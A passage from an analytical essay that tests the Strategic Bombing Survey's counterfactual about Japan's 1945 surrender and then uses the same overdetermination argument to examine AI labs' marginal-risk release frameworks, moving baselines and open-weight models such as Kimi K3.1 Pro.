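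Suzuki told them in December that the council had kept preparing to fight an American landing until the atomic bomb appeared, when it realized that the United States might no longer need to land. One historian quoted in *The Levers of Influence* says that only Kido supported the Survey's opinion and that everyone else expected Japan to fight on indefinitely. When the physicist Freeman Dyson asked the historian Robert Butow when Japan would have surrendered without the bomb and the Russians, Butow said that the Japanese leaders themselves didn't know.

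Butow's answer also limits what the critics can claim, because if the leaders did not know, Konoye's guess that the war would have lasted all year is no more reliable than Kido's view that it could have ended sooner.

The witnesses who credited the bomb also had reasons to do so. Navy Minister Yonai said on 12 August that the atomic bomb and the Soviet attack were "gifts from the gods", because Japan could now stop fighting without admitting to trouble at home. Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, notes two readings of this remark. It may show that the bomb was a pretext for leaders who already feared unrest. But the Japanese historian Sadao Asada took a similar remark as evidence that the bomb was probably necessary, since leaders who need a pretext may not act until they have one.

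### The air force, the navy and the invasion

The Army's airmen and the Navy both had a stake in the Survey's findings. The airmen wanted an independent air force, and the Navy wanted credit and money for its ships and carrier planes. Gentile (2001), in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, finds that the airmen deliberately shaped the Survey's questions about Germany because they expected a civilian-led study to help them after the war. In the Pacific study, General Orvil Anderson spoke for the airmen and Admiral Ralph Ofstie for the Navy. The published summary left out some of the praise for carrier aircraft from the drafts and recommended a separate service for strategic air operations.

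Gentile describes the Survey's reports as a loose collection, some of them written "more to shape the future than to assess the past". He argues that the staff started from the American theory of strategic bombing, in which planes win by destroying an enemy's capacity to make war, and so could not test that theory impartially. He doesn't accuse them of inventing evidence. Both services later quoted the reports in congressional hearings, and writers such as Blackett, who had his own reading of the German evidence, also used them.

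Rivalry between the airmen and the Navy probably limited exaggeration when the question was how much damage came from planes and how much from ships. But neither had any reason to challenge the claim that Japan would have surrendered without an invasion, because an invasion was mainly the job of the ground army. (This last point is an inference from the services' interests, not one of Gentile's findings.) Bernstein similarly observes that, of the American commanders usually quoted as saying after the war that the bombs had been unnecessary, probably only General Eisenhower was not promoting his own service.

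### The case for the Survey

Meilinger (2001), in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, a review of Gentile's book, objects that studying how the Survey worked is different from measuring what bombing did. That is fair. Nitze's conviction explains why he might have been careless, but it doesn't make him wrong, as his biographer acknowledges.

The staff were also willing to report failure. Nitze's own study of the German ball-bearing industry found no evidence that the attacks on it had measurably reduced essential war production, which was hardly what the airmen wanted to hear. *Determining the Effects of the Allied Air Offensive* calls the Survey's findings "unimpeachable". That is too generous to the surrender opinion, but much of the physical evidence behind it was strong:

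- Japanese industry was producing about 40 percent of its 1944 peak by July 1945.
- The average person was eating about 1,680 calories a day, down from about 2,000 before the war.
- Just before the surrender, 68 percent of people thought Japan could not win, up from 19 percent in March.
- American planes dropped 42,700 tons of bombs in July and were due to reach 115,000 tons a month.

The attack on Japan's railways had barely started. The Survey's staff estimated that 5,200 tons of bombs, about an eighth of the total dropped in July, could have cut the network into isolated pieces and stopped most coal and food from moving. This makes it hard to believe that Japan could have fought on for years, even if every date in the report is too early.

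Most of this evidence concerns Japan's ability to fight, but the opinion is about when its leaders would have given up. Bernstein quotes another of the Survey's reports that draws this distinction: "the recognition of the defeat is a political act". The *Summary Report* also notes that Japan's rulers did not consider themselves bound by public opinion, and that most people would probably have faced death passively if the Emperor had ordered it. The US Army Heritage and Education Center warns that the detailed reports do not always support the claims in the summary volumes, which were written by people strongly committed to air power.

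The Survey seems to have had good evidence that Japan would eventually have surrendered without the bombs, weak evidence that it would have done so by 1 November, and no basis for using the word "certainly".

### Why the leaders gave in

Frank's *Ending the Asia-Pacific War* explains that in the summer of 1945 Japan's leaders planned for an American landing on Kyushu, the southernmost main island, where they hoped to kill so many Americans that the United States would offer better terms. By August they had 14 divisions on the island and about 10,700 aircraft, many of them for suicide attacks. American planners had expected no more than ten divisions and 3,000 aircraft.

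Japan's plan depended on an American invasion. If the United States could win without landing, Japan's army had nothing left to bargain with. Suzuki said the council realized this after Hiroshima. This complicates the Survey's counterfactual, which also assumes no invasion. The Japanese might have surrendered sooner if they had known that no invasion was coming, but otherwise they might have kept waiting behind their defenses while people starved.

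The political scientist Robert Pape also starts from the military plan but reaches a different conclusion about the bomb. His 1993 article *Why Japan Surrendered* distinguishes punishment (hurting civilians until their government gives in) from denial (convincing a government that its military strategy cannot work). He argues that the blockade and the Soviet attack caused the surrender through denial, and that the destruction of cities, including Hiroshima, mattered little. Japan's government had not surrendered even after bombers destroyed about 40 percent of the built-up area of 66 cities.

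However, a government can go on fighting long after its strategy has failed. The three council members who most wanted to fight on evidently did not think their strategy was hopeless, even on 9 August. Air University's *Bombing to Win* raises a similar problem in Europe, where Germany did not surrender until the Soviet army held Berlin.

Asada and Frank think Hiroshima mattered more than the Soviet attack. Asada argues that it was the greater shock because it was unexpected and struck Japan itself, while the Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. Their main evidence is what Japan's leaders said in the two days between the bombing and the Soviet attack. According to one witness, Foreign Minister Togo proposed accepting the Potsdam terms at a cabinet meeting on 7 August. Kido recalled the Emperor saying on the same day that Japan "must bow to the inevitable", and on 8 August the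 Emperor told Togo to end the war as soon as possible.

Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, finds most of this evidence weaker than it looks. Togo's memoirs mention no such proposal. Kido wanted to show the Emperor as the man who had saved Japan, and his diary for 7 August doesn't record the words he later remembered. Most importantly, Togo sent an urgent telegram to Moscow after the cabinet meeting, asking again for the Soviet government's reply. Japan had been hoping that the Soviet Union would help negotiate a peace, and it kept that hope after Hiroshima, until the Soviet Union declared war.

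Hasegawa also points out that the council did not meet until 9 August, three days after Hiroshima and a few hours after the Soviet attack. This is weaker evidence than the telegram, because the delay doesn't show that the leaders thought the bomb unimportant. Suzuki had ordered a meeting before he heard about the Soviet attack, but his staff could not arrange it sooner because some military leaders had other commitments. The army was also still investigating whether the weapon had really been atomic.

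Suzuki's own words support both sides. He told the Survey that the atomic bomb had ended the plan to fight a landing, but according to his biography, he made up his mind only when he learned of the Soviet attack. Hasegawa concludes that Soviet entry alone might have brought a surrender before 1 November, but that the atomic bombs alone would not have. The telegram makes his first claim plausible. His second is less certain, because nobody knows how long Japan would have waited for Moscow's answer while the United States dropped more atomic bombs.

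Bernstein, despite his criticism of the Survey, also thinks the bombs were very likely unnecessary. He thinks Japan would probably have surrendered before 1 November if the United States had waited for the Soviet attack, continued the conventional bombing and blockade, and let Japan keep its Emperor in a reduced role. The Survey's staff thought Japan would have surrendered even without a Soviet attack, so people who cite Bernstein and the Survey together to argue that the bombs were unnecessary are combining two different claims.

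### An economy destroyed twice over

The Survey's staff wrote that Japan's economy was in large part "being destroyed twice over", by the blockade and by bombing. For example, air attacks destroyed about 83 percent of oil refining capacity, but the blockade had already left most of the refineries without oil to refine. Either the blockade or the bombing alone would have stopped most of Japan's oil refining.

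This is overdetermination, meaning that several causes were each sufficient for the outcome, so removing one would not have prevented it. Together, the bombing and the blockade had reduced oil refining to less than 15 percent of its 1943 level, and either could have done most of that by itself. If an investigator removes only the bombing, oil production hardly changes, so the bombing appears to have done almost nothing. The same test makes the blockade appear just as harmless.

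Not every industry was like this. Bombing destroyed only about 35 percent of the capacity to make light metals, but aluminum production fell by 91 percent, mainly because the blockade had cut off the ore. In that case the bombing added little. An investigator has to look at each cause separately to tell a weak cause from a strong one that acted alongside others.

The surrender is harder to analyze than oil because the two shocks came three days apart. Four different accounts all fit what happened:

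| Account of the surrender | Without the atomic bombs | Without Soviet entry | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither was needed (the Survey) | Surrender by 1 November | Surrender by 1 November | Surrender by 1 November |
| Soviet entry was enough, the bombs were not (close to Hasegawa) | Surrender by 1 November | War continues | War continues |
| Either was enough | Surrender by 1 November | Surrender by 1 November | War continues |
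| Both were needed | War continues | War continues | War continues |

In three of the four rows, Japan surrenders by 1 November without the atomic bombs, but the bombs are a weak cause in only two of those. In the third row, they are strong enough to end the war alone, and they look unnecessary only because the Soviet attack was equally strong. Japan would have surrendered anyway in that row, but this doesn't show how powerful the bombs were. Claims that dangerous help from an AI model is available anyway can have the same gap in reasoning.

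### Eleven weeks of war

All four rows also count a surrender on 15 August and one on 31 October as the same outcome. Bernstein cites Newman's estimate that about 100,000 people were dying each week throughout Asia, many of them civilians in the countries Japan had occupied. At that rate, another eleven weeks of war, from 15 August to 31 October, would have meant about 1.1 million more deaths. A surrender on 31 December, the Survey's later date, would have meant nearly 2 million.

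Newman's rate is contested, and it includes deaths from hunger and disease, which a surrender does not end immediately. But the conclusion would hold at a much lower rate. Higher estimates put the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki at about 210,000 in total. If the bombs shortened the war by eleven weeks, they prevented more deaths than they caused as long as the surrender saved more than about 19,000 people a week, which is less than a fifth of Newman's rate.

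The length of the delay matters just as much. If the Soviet attack would have ended the war by the end of August anyway, the bombs shortened it by about two weeks. At Newman's rate, that saved 200,000 lives, roughly as many people as the bombs killed. If a two-week delay and an eleven-week delay were equally likely, the average delay would be 6.5 weeks, or 650,000 deaths. So even if Japan would quite likely have surrendered soon without the bombs, the expected number of deaths from waiting could still be large.

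Waiting for a surrender would also have killed many people in Japan itself. Hasegawa notes that fire bombs killed more than 10,000 Japanese in the eleven days between the Potsdam Declaration and Hiroshima. At that rate, they would have killed about 70,000 more by the end of October, and the Americans were planning to drop far more bombs each month. Frank adds that the blockade threatened millions with starvation.

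A later surrender might also have been less complete. Japan had between four and five million servicemen across Asia and the Pacific, and American commanders doubted that all of them would obey an order to stop. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) describes Secretary of War Stimson warning Truman on 10 August that, without such an order, the fighting outside Japan could be as bloody as twenty more battles like Iwo Jima or Okinawa. The Emperor did give the order, and most of the armies obeyed.

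The United States may have had options other than the atomic bombs or eleven more weeks of war. In *Was There a Diplomatic Alternative?* (2021), Hasegawa argues that the war might have ended sooner if Stalin had signed the Potsdam Declaration and the declaration had promised Japan a constitutional monarchy. If such an offer had ended the war on 1 August, it would have saved about 200,000 lives at Newman's rate, in addition to the people the atomic bombs killed.

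Frank doubts that an offer to keep the throne would have worked by itself. In July, Japan's ambassador in Moscow told Togo that the best terms Japan could hope for were unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, and Togo rejected even that. But Togo was still waiting for Soviet help. If Stalin had signed the declaration, Togo would have known that help was not coming.

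## Release decisions: when the danger is said to be available anyway

If two AI models offer the same dangerous help, each company can truthfully say that withholding its own model would change little, because people could use the other one. This overdetermination can make both models look harmless, just as it can make the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack each look unnecessary to Japan's surrender. The argument matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. In 2024, researchers turned it into a formal method for judging these models.

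### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the risk of misuse that open models add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For each kind of misuse, they want analysts to take six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
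3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defenses.
5. Judge how easily people could strengthen the defenses in response.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They tried this on two examples, which show that the method doesn't always favor release. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Free tools for the job had long been available to hackers, no attacker was known to have succeeded at it with an open model, and defenders could use the same models and had better access to the systems. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had been making such images in Photoshop for years, but someone could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and then people with little skill could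 use it on a laptop.

The main argument for comparing a tool with a baseline is that, without one, people can call almost any useful tool dangerous. If the only test were whether a criminal might find a tool helpful, chemistry textbooks and search engines would both fail. Banning either would greatly harm honest users and barely inconvenience the criminal. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps in assessing added risk. They did not call those studies wrong, but said the studies alone did not show that open models had increased the risk.

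The fourth step is the weak point, because a lack of evidence can easily be mistaken for evidence of a small effect. Kapoor and colleagues cited the RAND and OpenAI trials of early 2024 to support their doubts about biological risk. Those trials found no significant uplift, but they were too small to rule out a worrying one.

The sixth step offers some protection against this. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their judgment about software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. The NCSC's account of the attacks of autumn 2026 casts doubt on the first assumption, so a reader can see that the judgment should be reconsidered.

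Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their framework is "not a complete framework for making release decisions". It provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, and it covers only risks that someone has already thought of.

### The American report of July 2024

Five months later, the American government used the same kind of comparison. Under an executive order, the Department of Commerce had to study powerful models with public weights, and its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the result as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). According to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency assessed the specific risks of open weights rather than the general risks of AI. The agency concluded that the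 government "should not restrict the wide availability of model weights". In a fact sheet published the same day, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring instead.

This comparison measures only the risk that openness adds. If an open model and a closed one would help an attacker equally, the marginal risk of openness is zero, however dangerous both models are. That is the right calculation for deciding whether open models need their own rules, but it can't show whether AI in general has become too dangerous. The advice to keep monitoring was also important, because a finding about the models of July 2024 is weak evidence about those of 2026.

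### Uplift in company thresholds

AI companies use the comparison first to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, a danger belongs in the main categories only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with older tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law, keeps the 2021 baseline for biology but gives no year for cyberattacks.

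| Threshold | Operative words | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | "tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI, AI research | the equivalent of a good engineering assistant for every researcher | the same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | no stated baseline |
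| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | a world without generative AI |

The words "meaningful", "substantial" and "severe" have no numerical thresholds. If a model raised novices' success rate from 5 to 8 percent, one company could call that meaningful and another negligible without either breaking its own rules.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found this problem throughout the industry. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only written promises, so a company may do better or worse in practice. But Anterola and colleagues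 point out that companies often rely on private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves outsiders with little other evidence.

Companies have a reason to avoid numerical thresholds, since the evidence on biology is still too thin to support one. A vague threshold also does less harm if the company is cautious when in doubt. OpenAI, for example, says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

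### Clauses about rivals

The comparison comes up again when a company decides how strong its safeguards must be. Under the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain "more protective than the other AI developer", sharing information to back up that claim.

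The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another company. How much they achieve depends on the other company's safeguards. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 90 percent of attackers, its rival's stop 50 percent, and every attacker tries both models. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, 45 percent of attackers fail with both models (0.9 × 0.5), and the other 55 percent get help from at least one. If the stricter company relaxes its safeguards to stop only 51 percent, they are still stricter than its rival's, but the share of attackers who get help rises to about 75 percent.

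A change that large should fail OpenAI's condition about overall risk, provided someone measures it. The case for relaxing is much stronger if the rival's model is equally capable and open-weight, and someone has already stripped out its safeguards, because every attacker can then get help whatever the stricter company does.

Staying more careful than the least careful company keeps OpenAI from becoming the worst, but its standards can still fall whenever that company lowers its own. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lead to "collective weakening of standards over time". The clause also undoes part of the benefit of OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because rivals' latest releases can still influence how OpenAI handles the models that the baseline classes as dangerous.

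Anthropic's policy also depends on competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if others match them. It dropped its commitment to pause and turned some security measures into recommendations for the whole industry, though it did not weaken any safeguards already in place. Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards, because it promised to match their safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

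So far, competition has not stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from slowing down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in some of the company's training. OpenAI then delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model it had placed at its highest level of cyber danger, while it strengthened the safeguards (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", which is close to the opposite of saying that the danger is available anyway.

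### Ten small steps

A baseline that includes the latest models rises with every release. Suppose each of ten releases is 10 percent more dangerous than the one before:

| Release | Danger, if the starting level is 100 | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

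If ten models were released one after another, each 10 percent more dangerous than the one before, the last would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting level. A rule that allowed any model up to 15 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available would still approve all ten. If five companies each released two of these models within a year, each company could say that its own models had raised the danger by only about a fifth.

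Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, warn about this problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But part of their advice would make it worse. They recommend the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and only light checks for open models well below that level. As closed models improve, an open model that would have needed thorough testing one year could qualify for light checks the next, without being any less dangerous. They also ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold, which would help if developers acted on their findings.

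### Burned cities as a baseline

People's sense of what is normal in war can shift in a similar way. Selden (2016), in *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory*, recounts that German and Japanese attacks on cities outraged President Roosevelt and many others. American bombers prioritized military sites and factories until 1944, when they joined Britain in bombing whole German cities. In March 1945 they began burning Japanese cities, and within ten days they had destroyed 31 square miles of Tokyo, Nagoya, Osaka and Kobe. Selden finds no discernible wave of revulsion in the United States or Europe.

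By 6 August 1945, the United States had been burning whole Japanese cities for five months. Selden cites an estimate that the fire raids destroyed 180 square miles of 67 cities and killed more than 300,000 people. The two atomic bombs destroyed another 6.5 square miles, adding less than 4 percent to the total area, but they killed roughly a third to two thirds as many people as all the fire raids together, depending on which estimates are right. Anyone who looked only at the area destroyed could have thought the new weapon added little to the existing campaign.

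The historian Michael Gordin argues in *Endings*, the first chapter of a book about August 1945, that many planners and politicians considered the atomic bomb partly "ordinary". They thought dropping it needed no more military justification than starting the fire raids had, which was little or none. The planes that carried the atomic bombs flew from Tinian, the Pacific island where most of the B-29s that burned Japanese cities were also based. Many people there saw the atomic bomb as a more efficient firebomb that needed fewer planes. They kept preparing a third, probably for Tokyo on 19 August, because almost nobody expected two to be enough. Gordin thinks people came to see the weapon as unique mainly after Japan surrendered, when they looked for an extraordinary cause to explain the war's sudden end.

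Gordin acknowledges that some people close to the scientists considered the bomb special from the start, and that Truman and his advisers sometimes did too. Gordin also separates the military question from the moral one, so the fact that officers saw no need for a new military justification doesn't show that the earlier raids were right.

The history in Gordin's chapter suggests one way a moving baseline can mislead, though the chapter is not about AI. The United States had carried out the conventional raids that made the atomic bomb look ordinary. A company that compares a new model only with its own previous one likewise treats its past decisions as part of the background. The parallel is limited because the planners of 1945 were not estimating added risk, while AI companies at least publish tests that others can criticize.

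### Fixed baselines, dated baselines and total limits

A company can avoid the moving baseline by always comparing its models with a world without AI, as Google DeepMind does for cyberattacks. The combined effect of the ten small steps would then be obvious. The objection is that this counts the danger added by earlier models against the latest one. In the example, the first nine releases raise the danger from 100 to 236 and the tenth adds only 24, so blocking the tenth would prevent about 15 percent of the total increase. A world without AI also becomes harder to study as more people use AI every day.

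A dated baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, is easier to define than a present-day world in which nobody had developed AI, because evaluators can list the tools that existed then. But defenses also change. If DNA suppliers now screen orders more carefully than they did in 2021, some help that would have been dangerous then may be less dangerous today. Someone also has to decide when the date is too old. Moving it from 2021 to 2026 would remove five years of added danger from the comparison at once.

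A limit on total risk would make the starting point less important. Tse and colleagues suggest something close to this. They would weigh a model's abilities, its likely misusers and the conditions of its use against the amount of harm that society can absorb, so the same model might be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. In the example, a limit of twice the original danger would stop the eighth release, even though it was no bigger a step than the previous seven, because the earlier developers would have used up the allowance. No single company can enforce such a limit on the others, and setting one requires estimates of total harm that nobody can yet make reliably for biology.

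Publishing the total risk is easier than limiting it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's new risk reports should cover models that are dangerous in absolute terms, even when they add little to what other companies offer. Readers can then see both the total risk and the risk a model adds. Comparing a model with current alternatives is still the right way to predict what withholding it would achieve, but it can't show that a series of individually acceptable releases has become dangerous as a whole.

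### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent. Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November. A month later, the model led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

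Compared with the same model without the filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro is safer. It fails 19 percent of the test instead of 9.5 percent, or twice as much. Compared with its predecessor, it scores 48 points higher. Without filtering the gain would have been 57.5 points, so the filtering removed about a sixth of it. Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some performance, but the model it released is still far better at hacking than the one before. (A test score is not a measure of harm, so nobody can conclude that the model is two and a half times as dangerous.)

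Moonshot could also point out that some closed models of that autumn could complete whole simulated attacks. People made a similar argument from AISLE's small-model test, saying that other models could already do much of what a new model does. But an attacker can't use those closed models freely. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber safeguards, and the company restricts access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi privately and retrain it. For an attacker whom OpenAI would refuse, the relevant baseline is the best model he could otherwise use, which may be much weaker than the best model in existence.

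Filtering the training data does have an advantage over adding safeguards later. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data were much harder to retrain for harmful purposes than models patched afterwards, and did equally well on unrelated tasks. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that an attacker supplies, such as hacking manuals. Researchers also don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. The modest drop in Kimi's score may mean that much of its hacking skill comes from ordinary programming knowledge, which Moonshot could not remove without ruining the model for its customers.

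Because an attacker may retrain an open model, Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced team could get out of it, as well as how it behaves on release. They also recommend releasing models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It let selected security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after the safety evaluations. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after releasing the model. Moonshot can't take the weights back, so a developer who compares the next open model with what people can already download will use a baseline of at least 81 percent on this test.
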